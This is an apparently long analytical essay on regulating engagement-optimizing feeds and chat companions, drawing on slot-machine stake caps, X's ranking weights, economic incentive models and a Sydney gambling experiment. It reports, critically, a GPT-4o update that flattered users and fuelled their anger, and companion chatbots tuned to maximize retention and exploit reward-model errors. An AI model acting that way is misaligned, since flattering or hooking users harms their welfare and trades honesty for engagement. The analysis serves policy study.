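# Regulating what engagement-optimizing AI is built to maximize, or how its operators behave: evidence from gambling machines, feeds and chat companions

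## What can be regulated: the objective, the settings or the operator's conduct

Engagement-optimizing AI is software that chooses or writes what a person sees next in order to increase some measure of use, such as time spent, clicks, replies or return visits. The two kinds that matter most here are chat companions, which are chatbots people use for an ongoing personal relationship, and the recommender systems that select and order posts in social media feeds. The operator, meaning the business that runs such a system, often earns more the longer people stay, including people harmed by using it. Lawmakers who want to limit the harm can regulate the system or the operator's conduct. Governments have tried both with gambling machines for decades, which makes those machines a useful test case, although unlike feeds and chatbots they do not learn from the people who use them.

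### One slot machine, two rules

A slot machine, which regulators call an "electronic gaming machine", may be a cabinet in a pub or a game on a phone. Some players lose more than they can afford. A government could cap the stake on each spin, or it could leave the machine alone and require the venue to look out for players in trouble, talk to them and, if necessary, stop serving them. The cap changes the machine for everyone who plays it, whereas the duty has no effect until someone at the venue notices a particular player and acts.

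The effect of the cap depends on how the machine works, which the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work* explains for policy makers. When the player presses the button, a random number generator draws numbers. The software matches them to positions on a list of symbols for each virtual reel, then checks the resulting combination against a table of prizes. The press of the button settles the result, and the spinning reels are an animation. The symbol lists and the prize table together fix the return to player, which is the share of the money staked that the game pays back on average over the long run, and one minus that share is the average price of a bet.

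The expected loss follows directly. Each spin costs the player, on average, the stake times that price, and an hour holds 3,600 seconds divided by the spin time. So:

expected hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × (1 − return to player)

*Cost of Play*, a leaflet from the Canadian provincial gambling operator Manitoba Liquor & Lotteries, gives players the same formula in slightly different words: bet size times bets per hour times house advantage.

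British rules for online slots limit two of the three terms. Under the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the maximum stake per game cycle is £5 for adults aged 25 or over and £2 for younger adults, and games must start at least 2.5 seconds apart. At an assumed return to player of 95%, someone who stakes £5 every 2.5 seconds makes 1,440 spins an hour, stakes £7,200 and loses £360 on average.

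| Stake | Spin time | Spins per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | £360 |
| £2 | 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | £144 |
| £5 | 5 seconds | 720 | £180 |
| £2 | 5 seconds | 720 | £72 |

The five-second spin is also a realistic alternative. Slots kept the shorter time, but the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* imposed five seconds on other online casino games, except poker between players.

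All of these limits act on the rate of loss and put no ceiling on the total. Know Your Odds, an Australian information site for gamblers, calculates the loss per session as time played, divided by seconds per spin, times house edge, times wager. Doubling both the spin time and the time played leaves the result unchanged, so a player who responds to the five-second spin by staying two hours instead of one loses £360 again. A player under the £2 cap loses the same amount in two and a half hours. The UK government's *Consultation on proposals for a maximum stake limit for online slots games* was fairly open about aiming at speed, justifying a cap by the "potential for high losses in a short period of time". Only experiments and real rule changes can show whether players stay longer when a machine slows down.

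When using the formula, it is easy to confuse money staked with money lost. In the Queensland Government's *Gaming machines and gambling odds refresher course*, a cartoon gambler plays 25 lines at 20 spins a minute on a one-cent machine and learns that this comes to $300 an hour. That is the amount staked. At Queensland's minimum return of 85% for clubs and pubs, the expected loss would be $45 an hour.

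An average also describes few actual sessions. The Australian Institute reports that the country's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, simulated a game called Black Rhino with $30 to spend, $1.50 bets and a spin every five seconds. The money lasted 13 minutes and 4 seconds on average, but the median was under four minutes. A few long sessions pulled the average up. The formula is therefore good for comparing rules and predicting losses across thousands of players, but it predicts a single session poorly.

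It also has no term for sounds, lights or the fanfare that plays after a small payout. These features can raise losses only by leading people to bet more, faster or for longer.

The formula for a slot machine player's expected losses also predicts the operator's revenue, because the venue and its suppliers gain what the player loses, before tax and costs. The Australian Institute of Family Studies reported that gamblers in Australia were losing over $14 billion a year on these machines, or 62% of the country's total gambling revenue. Few other industries tie the firm's income so closely to the customer's losses. A rule that halves expected losses also halves the operator's income.

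### How a feed ranks posts

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and legal centre at Columbia University, describes a feed as working in three stages. The system first picks a pool of candidate posts, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It then scores each one. Finally, it assembles the feed, mostly in order of score, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements.

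The score is where engagement comes in. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), it is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will do various things with the post:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented case. The notes that X (2026) published with its ranking code in May list fifteen such predictions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and the last few have negative weights. In August the company released the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, though the release alone doesn't prove that the live feed uses them. Social Media Today lists some of the values: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's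 link, and −234 for a report.

An example with invented probabilities shows how these weights affect ranking. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply from a certain user, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A political taunt has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 and ranks above the photo. Cutting the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 would put the photo ahead, 0.06 to 0.05. With the original weights, a 0.1% chance that this user reports the taunt would lower its score by 0.234, to -0.024.

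The weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post that works through the code, uses this to correct a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight must be large for a tiny probability to affect the ranking.

People at the company choose these weights and can change them in an afternoon. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave an example in a post that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). When people replied angrily to posts, the system learned to show them more of what angered them. The team therefore gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and Bier wrote that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller increase. For original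 posts between people who follow each other, a bonus of 15 is added to the base weight of 5, which quadruples the weight. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait, but the episode shows that a single number can change how a feed affects its users, much as a maximum stake does for a slot machine.

A model learns the probabilities from each user's history, so nobody sets them, and X says it has removed every hand-built feature from the process. If the model learns that a user answers taunts, the feed can show that user taunts without an engineer deciding that it should.

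Such models learn partly from implicit signals, meaning behaviour that the operator treats as a preference the user never stated. Watch time is the obvious example, and because TikTok shows one video at a time, every swipe yields a measurement. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* credited the company for apparently leaving dwelling on a post out of the formula, reasoning that people stare at many things they would never endorse. The 2026 list of predictions includes dwelling.

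The kind of engagement an operator wants depends on what it sells. The Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which typically charge advertisers per view and so gain from long sessions, from Facebook and X, which more often charge for an action such as a click and so gain from active users. Users don't pay in either case, so the harm is harder to identify than at a slot machine. Any harm to the user has to be measured separately from the value of their time to advertisers.

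### How operators tune a chat companion

A chat companion uses a language model to write each reply, rather than ranking existing posts, and the model could answer any message in many ways. Operators steer it towards the replies they prefer in three main ways. They use a reward model to score replies, then use the scores to train the language model or select among its replies. They give the chatbot standing written instructions, called the prompt. They also run product tests that compare versions on real users.

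*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually frank description of how the companion app Chai optimized for engagement. The researchers trained a reward model on records of users' chats. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back at all. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without the reward model, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. These gains came from selecting among the language model's drafts, without changing its weights.

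Meta's version is more elaborate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tuned its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a model trained on their choices supplied the main reward. Other models predicted user behavior, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found such signals noisy and ended up using only two, continuing and giving a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Meta then tested candidate models on random groups of users for seven days and judged them by the breadth and depth of engagement.

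An operator can optimize a chatbot for engagement by changing only its instructions. *SAGE* (2026) describes how this works for Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Software rewrites Ash's prompt after studying its conversations, and the versions are compared in tests on real users, mainly by next-day retention. The paper defends this measure as practical because the system logs retention automatically, whereas depression questionnaires burden users and many drop out. It also reports that heavier users of Ash improve more on one such questionnaire. This could be because the chatbot helps or because people who are not getting better stop opening it, so it is weak evidence that return visits are a good proxy for health. A later paper on the same product, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026),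 combines the predicted chance that a user returns with signals about the user's welfare in a single score. The welfare signals are meant to limit how the chatbot can raise that chance.

These companies published their practices. Companion platforms rarely disclose how they reward their models, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes, so what the rest of the industry does is largely guesswork.

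Companion apps commonly sell subscriptions, and some carry advertising. Advertisers pay for attention, so extra minutes bring the operator extra money. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and the five hours cost the operator more in computing. A subscription business needs renewals, so a long conversation is useful to it mainly if it makes the user more likely to come back. Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall measure that commercial operators will often aim to optimize.

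### Four targets

A rule can take hold at four different places in this machinery. The examples below are illustrations, and some are not law anywhere.

| Target | Slot machine | Feed | Chat companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's incentive | A tax that rises with the losses of the heaviest players | A ban on selling advertising against minors' viewing | Liability for harm to dependent users |
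| The system's objective | Nothing inside the machine to regulate | No ranking by predicted watch time | No reward for replies because they prolong the chat |
| Design parameters | Maximum stake, minimum spin time | A ceiling on the weight of replies, no autoplay | A daily limit on messages, no unprompted messages |
| Operator conduct | Staff who approach players in trouble | Warnings to heavy users | Monitoring for signs of dependence, referral to help |

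The objective is the quantity that a system is trained, tuned or selected to maximize. A design parameter is a setting inside the system that a rule can fix or cap. Operator conduct is everything the business does around the system, including monitoring, warnings, interventions, marketing and exclusions. The incentive underlies all three because it is why the operator chose that objective and those settings.

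Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief on a planned European Union law, want legislators to target the incentive behind addictive features. They see these features as consequences of a basic conflict between providers, who profit from users' time and attention, and users, who would rather decide for themselves how to spend them. In their view, rules about single features or decisions treat only the symptoms. The brief asks for bans on hostile design, a longer blacklist of practices, a stricter standard of professional diligence, and a burden of proof that falls on the company, but nearly all of these measures regulate design and conduct rather than the incentive. An operator that complied in full would still earn more from users who stayed longer, so it would still have a reason to look for new features that nobody had thought to ban. To change that incentive,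 a rule would have to change what the operator gets paid for.

The objective and the parameters are clearly distinct in a slot machine but overlap in a feed. Each weight in X's formula is a parameter that a regulator could cap, but together the weights define the objective that the ranking maximizes. Capping the weight of replies would therefore change the objective slightly, and the operator could still adjust all the other weights in response.

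Chatbots raise a further difficulty because an objective can enter at more than one point. Suppose a law forbade Meta to train its characters on whether users continue the conversation. The law would not affect the main reward that Nie and colleagues describe, which comes from annotators who choose the more engaging reply. Nor would it affect the week-long tests in which the company compares new models by engagement. A rule against optimizing for engagement would have to cover the training data, the reward model and the tests that decide which version users get. Otherwise, the operator could remove the objective at one point and keep it at another.

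### A fixed setting and a learned objective

A slot machine has no aim of its own and follows its settings until a person changes them. Its designers aim for the most revenue per available customer and the most "time on device", according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies, and they pursue this by choosing prize tables, reel layouts and sounds. Casino managers make similar choices and can get them wrong. Many lower the house edge because they believe players will then stay longer. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, its researchers Anthony Lucas and A.K. Singh found no statistical difference in the number of spins even where the edge had more than doubled.

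When an AI system's objective is learned, the system can develop behaviour that nobody chose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind its general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The model had no flattery setting that a regulator could have capped. The update's changes included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic.

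This is the main limit on the comparison with gambling. A maximum stake holds whatever the player does, and anyone with the formula can calculate its effect on the hourly loss in advance. Evidence from gambling machines therefore bears directly on limits to design parameters, such as a pause between items or a cap on use, although a feed or chatbot that keeps learning may adapt around these limits, which a slot machine cannot do. The evidence on duties to monitor and intervene also carries over reasonably well, because a business has to carry out those duties in either case. The gambling record supports only inferences about rules on objectives, because no government has had to regulate what a slot machine maximizes.

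The inference still has some value, because a gambling company as a whole does search for revenue, though slowly and by hand. Its designers try a feature, see what it earns, and keep it or drop it. If manufacturers responded to a stake cap by finding other ways to recover the money, a feed operator that tests changes on live users every week would probably do the same, and faster. Evidence that a cap held up against slot machine designers would be less informative, because the cap might still fail against a system that searches automatically.

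## What theory predicts about each kind of rule

A cap reduces an operator's revenue without weakening its incentive to earn that revenue. Economists have studied this situation mainly in employment, where an employer pays for one part of a job and hopes the rest gets done too.

### Effort follows the measured reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

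In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer sees a noisy measure of one of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on that measure. A higher commission leads the worker to put more effort into the measured task. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, each further hour on the unmeasured task becomes harder on the worker, who does less of it. In the extreme case, where effort moves freely between the tasks and the employer needs some of both, the best commission is zero. A flat wage still gets some work done, because the model assumes people will do a certain amount without extra pay.

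An operator told to protect its users also has two tasks. It can measure revenue exactly, but nobody can easily measure whether a conversation with a gambler did any good. Its position is worse than the teacher's for two reasons. First, the regulator does not set the operator's commission, because customers or advertisers pay it. Second, an operator that protects a heavy user loses the income from that user, whereas a teacher who encourages creative thinking loses only some time for test practice.

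Suppose a customer loses £10,000 a year, more than he can afford, and an effective intervention would end those losses. If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering that the operator failed to act, and the fine is £50,000, the expected fine is £2,500. An operator that counted only money would not intervene. The same expected fine would make it help someone who loses £500, so the duty would work worst for the people with the largest losses.

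Such an operator would still do whatever the regulator can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that workers paid by volume may produce more but let quality fall. An operator judged by how many customers it contacts has a similar reason to send many short messages.

The prediction weakens when work on one task helps with the other, because in the model, paying for one then brings more of the other. For example, a gambling company's marketing data can also show which customers are in trouble, so monitoring may cost it little extra, though it still loses money when it acts on what it finds.

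An employer can get more of a neglected task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to rely on prohibitions where results are hard to measure. Many offices ban personal calls altogether because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. An employer should ban the activity that would take up too much attention if allowed, which is not necessarily the least valuable one.

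Caps and bans on features follow the same logic. A regulator that cannot reward restraint can block some of the profitable alternatives to it, but the operator still earns the full return on the rest.

Users also adjust to rules. Delfabbro, Parke and colleagues (2021) complain in *Safer by design* that debates about a £2 maximum stake in Britain and a one-dollar maximum in Australia largely ignored whether gamblers would play for longer. They also warn that customers may move to a less regulated operator. Three of the five authors worked for Playtech, a gambling supplier with an interest in looser rules, but both points are reasonable. Such a shift of harmful use to another product, feature or provider is usually called displacement.

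The same paper questions what a stake cap would add to a proposed spending limit of £100 a month for customers who had not shown that they could afford more. At the 95% return to player assumed earlier, someone betting £5 every 2.5 seconds would reach that limit in about 17 minutes, and someone betting £2 at the same rate would reach it in about 42 minutes. The spending limit holds the monthly loss to £100 in both cases, so the stake cap only slows the player down. A stake cap matters more where no such limit exists or where customers can get around it by opening a second account.

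Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design suggest another remedy. They find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure, and pay strong incentives only to the first. Applied to operators, this would mean making a separate body responsible for protecting users, with an income that does not depend on the operator's revenue. That body would need the operator's data and the power to act on it.

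### Why good intentions may not be enough

So far the problem has been the operator's motive, but an operator with good motives can also serve users badly. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model an operator that wants to make users happy but sees only what they do. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

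The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item in the feed, the impulsive side wants another with probability *p*, and the user then carries on without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its span. The two expected totals are:

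items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the user is glad of. The second covers the items shown after the user has had enough, each of which lowers welfare by *W* and provides no benefit. The formulas do not apply if the user expects welfare to be negative, because the user then never opens the feed.

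With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising moreishness alone has the following effect.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If an operator raised *p* step by step, sessions would grow longer until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

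Welfare cannot fall below zero here because the user foresees how the session will go. Someone who opens an app out of habit may not foresee this, so their welfare can be negative. In a simpler example, feed A gives a net value of +1 per item, and the user continues after each item with probability 0.8, so the average session is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 items and welfare is 5. Feed B gives −0.5 per item with a continuation probability of 0.95, so the average session is 20 items and welfare is −10. An operator that maximizes session length will choose feed B.

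However, sessions also lengthen when content improves so that *q* rises, and in that case users are better off. Neither the operator nor a regulator with the same data can tell from session length alone whether longer sessions are good for users. A rule that penalized long sessions would therefore penalize feeds that people value as well as feeds they regret using.

Moreishness is not the only reason engagement can mislead. The paper shows that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

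The model also gives some support to rules on design parameters. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If every item is worth 2 and *p* never exceeds 0.1, the user loses at most 0.22 units of welfare compared with the best available feed. If *p* can reach 0.8, that upper bound rises to 8. Autoplay plausibly raises *p*, since the next item starts without the user deciding to continue. Banning autoplay could therefore make maximizing engagement less harmful without changing the objective.

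The effect of any such rule still depends on the feed. In the model, a break reminder is an item with little value and little pull that leaves the user's appetite intact. If one item in ten is a break with no value or pull, the session in the feed with p = 0.8 shortens from 9 items to about 8.1, counting the breaks, and welfare rises from 1 to about 1.9. In the feed with p = 0, the same breaks lower welfare from 5 to about 4.4, because they only interrupt something the user was enjoying.

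### Replacing one objective with another

Goodhart's law is the standard warning against requiring AI to maximize a better objective than engagement. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later made the more general point that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it.

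Suppose an operator ranks posts by users' answers to "Was this worth your time?" instead of by watch time. Each rating reflects the post's benefit to the user plus an error, so a system that selects for high ratings selects for both. It will find useful posts, but also posts that flatter the reader or beg for a good rating, even if the highly rated posts in today's feed may be the ones that do people good.

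How much damage this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two outcomes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning very large ones are not especially rare. In the weak case, further optimization stops helping because the highest scores carry almost no information about the real goal. In the strong case, it makes matters worse. A few highly rated posts with terrible effects would barely change an average, but a ranking system might put them at the top.

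A correlation in past data is therefore weak support for a new objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that the policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the goal. For example, the finding that heavier users of the mental health chatbot Ash improved more would not justify training the chatbot to make people use it more, even if use caused the improvement at current levels. The same paper adds that some proxies still track the goal when they are optimized, so each one has to be tested under as much optimization as it will face in use.

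Weaker optimization may also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an idealized agent, that pursuing an imperfect objective can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, although a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same objective would do great harm. If a companion app drafts several replies and sends the one its reward model scores highest, a regulator could limit the number of drafts. Choosing the best of four replies exploits the reward model's errors less than choosing the best of a thousand. Such a rule would restrain the pursuit of the objective by capping a design parameter, though the theorem doesn't show where to set the cap.

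Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether engagement and satisfaction rise together, partly because surveys yield far too little data to guide a whole system. A survey is also more reliable when the system does not optimize for it. They also consider regretted use, the gap between the time people wanted to spend and the time they spent. It is a helpful diagnostic but a bad target, because an operator could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away. Experiments must determine how well substitute ranking signals work on real feeds.

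### How much weight engagement gets

Most proposals would keep engagement in the objective and add other terms to restrain it. The balance between the terms then matters, particularly because feeds change the people they measure, which can make a small error grow. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which recommendations alter what users want and do, and the system learns from the altered behaviour.

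Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, analyse the feedback loop between recommendations and opinions with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to their own outputs. In their model, users hold opinions on several topics, influence one another and are pulled back towards their deeper beliefs. Recommendations also shift these opinions. The operator's objective rewards engagement, represented as agreement between recommendations and opinions. It penalizes polarization, drift from the opinions people would hold without recommendations, a mismatch between recommendations and current opinions, very strong recommendations, and differences in what neighbouring users see.

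They derive a condition under which the objective is well behaved. If each weight is the same for all users and topics, it reads:

P + D + M > (E + 2M)² / 4(S + M)

Here *E* is the weight on engagement, and *P*, *D*, *M* and *S* are the weights on polarization, drift, mismatch and strength. If all four penalty weights are 1, the left side is 3. With an engagement weight of 2, the right side is 2 and the condition holds. With an engagement weight of 3, the right side is 3.125 and the condition fails. When it fails, the policy with the best score may let opinions move apart without limit, or there may be no best policy, only a series of ever better ones. In another of the paper's examples, exactly at the boundary of the condition, the objective has no penalty for one direction of change, and the optimal policy lets opinions move without limit in that direction.

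The threshold is not an estimate for any real feed, because Mariano and Frasca assume that the operator observes every opinion, knows exactly who influences whom and can recommend any position at any strength. The result still suggests that a rule requiring an operator only to "take account of" wellbeing could fail, because the operator could comply by adding a wellbeing term with too little weight to matter.

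The condition also depends only on relative weights, since doubling all of them changes nothing. The same is true of a feed that sorts posts by a weighted sum. Suppose a law capped the weight of a reply on X at 1. The company could divide every weight by five, so that a reply counted 1 instead of 5 and a like 0.1 instead of 0.5, without changing the order of the posts. The law would have to cap the ratio of a reply's weight to the other weights instead. A maximum stake can't be avoided by rescaling because it is an amount of money.

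### Which type of standard suits which problem

Regulators in other fields have long had to choose between two kinds of rule. A design standard, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call technology-based regulation, tells firms what equipment to use or what steps to take. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Their paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, adds a third kind, management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them. The paper also sets out when each kind is likely to work.

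| Type of rule | Conditions that suit it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Firms are alike and their technology changes slowly | A minimum spin time; no autoplay |
| Performance standard | The regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost | A ceiling on the share of users who report losing control |
| Management-based regulation | Firms differ or change quickly, and results are hard to measure | A yearly assessment of a feed's risks to minors, with a plan to reduce them |

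In meat inspection, one of their cases, American inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot reveal microbes. Rules issued in 1996 made each processor identify the points where contamination could arise, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct failures and keep records. Other laws of this type require less. Massachusetts made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less of them, but the users did not have to carry out the plans or make them public.

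Slot machines suit design standards because they all work in much the same way and a regulator can test one on a bench. Feeds and chat companions vary more and change from week to week, so a detailed design standard may soon be out of date. Harm to their users is also hard to measure, which rules out most performance standards. By elimination, the framework points to management-based regulation for feeds and chat companions.

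However, Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator makes them take the public goal seriously. A meat processor has some reason of its own to take that goal seriously, because a company known for making people ill will not last long, but an operator that earns most from its heaviest users has much less reason. Feeds and companions therefore meet the conditions that favour management-based regulation, but their operators have a conflict of interest that undermines it.

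The three types do not correspond exactly to the division between rules on systems and rules on conduct. A rule to "watch for signs of harm" leaves much to the operator's judgement. A requirement to phone every customer who loses £1,000 in a day is a design standard for conduct, and an inspector can check compliance against the call log. A ban on ranking by predicted watch time is also a design standard, but an inspector would have to look inside the system to enforce it.

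### Changing the incentive

Taxes and public ownership address the operator's motive directly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when nobody can measure one task, the only way to encourage it is to lower the reward for the measured one. The best commission on the measured task can even be negative, which amounts to a tax on something useful.

With an 80% tax on gambling revenue, the operator would keep only £2,000 of the £10,000 a year that the customer loses. That is less than the expected fine of £2,500, so the operator would now be better off intervening. The tax would reduce how much the operator loses whenever it protects a customer. It would not stop the operator from looking for new ways to raise revenue, because a feature that costs nothing to add and brings in an extra £1 million would still leave it £200,000 better off.

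A government can only tax what it can measure, as Coglianese and Lazer point out. Online gambling companies record each customer's losses, so a government could tax the largest losses more heavily. For a feed, the obvious tax base is minutes of use, but a tax on minutes would fall on good content as well as content that is hard to stop consuming. A government that comes to rely on the revenue also gains a financial interest in the taxed behaviour continuing.

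Public ownership can weaken the commission for the people who run the business. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that fast-food franchisees typically kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants, doing nearly the same job, usually had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In their model, the difference comes from who owns the restaurant, because a salaried manager with a sales bonus would neglect things that are hard to measure, such as its long-term value. By analogy, salaried managers of a state gambling company should have less reason to pursue heavy losers, unless the treasury gives them a revenue target. Norway's state monopoly on gaming machines offers a test.

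But neither measure supplies the missing information. A well-meaning public broadcaster that judged its feed by watch time would make the same mistake as the benevolent operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

### Four predictions

The models lead to four predictions that evidence from gambling machines, feeds and chat companions could contradict.

1. A cap on a design parameter works on the margin that it caps and leaks through others. Someone who bets the maximum can cancel a cut from £5 to £2 only by playing two and a half times as long. Smaller increases in playing time, or some movement to other products, would cancel only part of the effect. If total losses returned to their old level, the leak would be complete.

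2. Operators underperform duties of conduct where performing them costs revenue. The shortfall should be greatest for the customers who spend the most and smallest for steps that a regulator can count. Operators that intervened as readily with their most profitable customers as with everyone else would be evidence against this.

3. A new objective helps users only if its measure tracks their welfare, and goes on doing so after the system has optimized for it. Testing this takes an experiment that changes the objective and then measures welfare in some other way.

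4. A rule on objectives needs a way to inspect them. The operator gains by keeping a profitable objective, and longer sessions can come from better content or from more moreish content, so usage figures alone will not expose a breach. The prediction would fail if outsiders could reliably work out what a system maximizes by watching how it behaves.

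## Experiments on the features of gambling machines

Players can respond to a cap in ways that weaken it. One way to test for this is to change only one setting on a real machine and watch people play. Researchers at the University of Sydney did this in 2001, in what they believed was the first such experiment in working venues.

### The Sydney experiment

In 2000 the Liquor Administration Board, a regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales, provisionally proposed cutting the maximum bet on gambling machines from $10 to $1, lengthening the minimum game from 3.5 to 5 seconds, and stopping machines from taking $50 and $100 notes. The industry paid for a test of these changes. *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines* (Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker, 2001) reported the full results. *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective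 Harm Minimization Strategies* (Sharpe, Walker and colleagues, 2005), a journal article, later reported the observations of play.

Manufacturers supplied a one-cent game called Pirates, with a return to player of 87.5%, in eight versions: the standard machine and every combination of the three changes. Four clubs each had all eight versions in one bank of machines, and seven hotels each had a standard machine beside one modified version. Volunteers played whatever they liked with their own money while a research assistant recorded their bets, time, money, drinks and cigarettes. Afterwards they filled in the South Oaks Gambling Screen, a questionnaire about gambling problems.

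Of the 779 people who took part, 634 completed the questionnaire, and 20% of those scored high enough to count as problem gamblers. The comparison between machines is based on 210 people who played the experimental versions. Separately, the venues' computers logged how much money went into each machine.

| Change | Time played | Number of bets | Money lost | Money put in per day, standard and modified machines |
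|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bet $1 | 4.6 minutes less | 11.7 fewer | $5.19 less | $441 and $275 |
| Five-second game | 2.7 minutes more | 6.7 more | $2.32 less | $506 and $386 |
| No notes above $20 | 1.5 minutes less | 0.6 fewer | $4.58 less | $461 and $233 |

Only the $1 maximum bet produced statistically significant differences in play. People on the $1 machines also drank and smoked a little less, perhaps only because they played for less time. They did not appear to make up for smaller bets by playing longer. Blaszczynski and colleagues suggested that a low maximum may make it harder to chase losses, which means betting more to win back money already lost. They concluded that, of the three changes, only the lower maximum was likely to reduce harm.

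Only 3.5% of players routinely bet more than $1, but 7.5% of problem gamblers did, compared with 2.3% of other players. A $1 cap would therefore affect problem gamblers at about three times the rate of other players, which is a good argument for it, although slightly less than half of the people affected would be problem gamblers. Players also barely noticed the lower maximum bet, which only one of more than 300 participants in a companion study of enjoyment could identify.

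The result is hard to explain by the same 3.5% of players alone. For them to account for the whole average saving of $5.19, each would have had to lose about $148 less. The researchers also tested players' ranks rather than their averages, and a change in so few players would barely affect the ranks. So the cap may also have affected people who occasionally bet above $1, or heavier players may have moved to the $10 machines. Chance is a less likely explanation. The researchers made 27 comparisons, and one or two would usually be significant by chance. Five were significant, all for the $1 maximum, but those five are not independent, since somebody who leaves early also makes fewer bets and has fewer drinks.

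The absence of a significant effect is weak evidence against the other two changes. Losses averaged $19.85 a session, with a standard deviation of $43.30, so a gap of a few dollars between two groups of about a hundred people could easily arise by chance. The estimated saving from the limit on notes was nearly as large as the saving from the cap. But the limit on notes may do little, because a player with a $50 note can change it at the bar and feed in smaller ones. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) proposed a stricter rule, a $20 limit on the cash a player can put into the machine at any one time. The Sydney experiment did not test this rule.

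The five-second minimum per bet constrained few players, since only 11.6% averaged less than five seconds a bet on the machines they normally used. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about a limit that would force many people to slow down.

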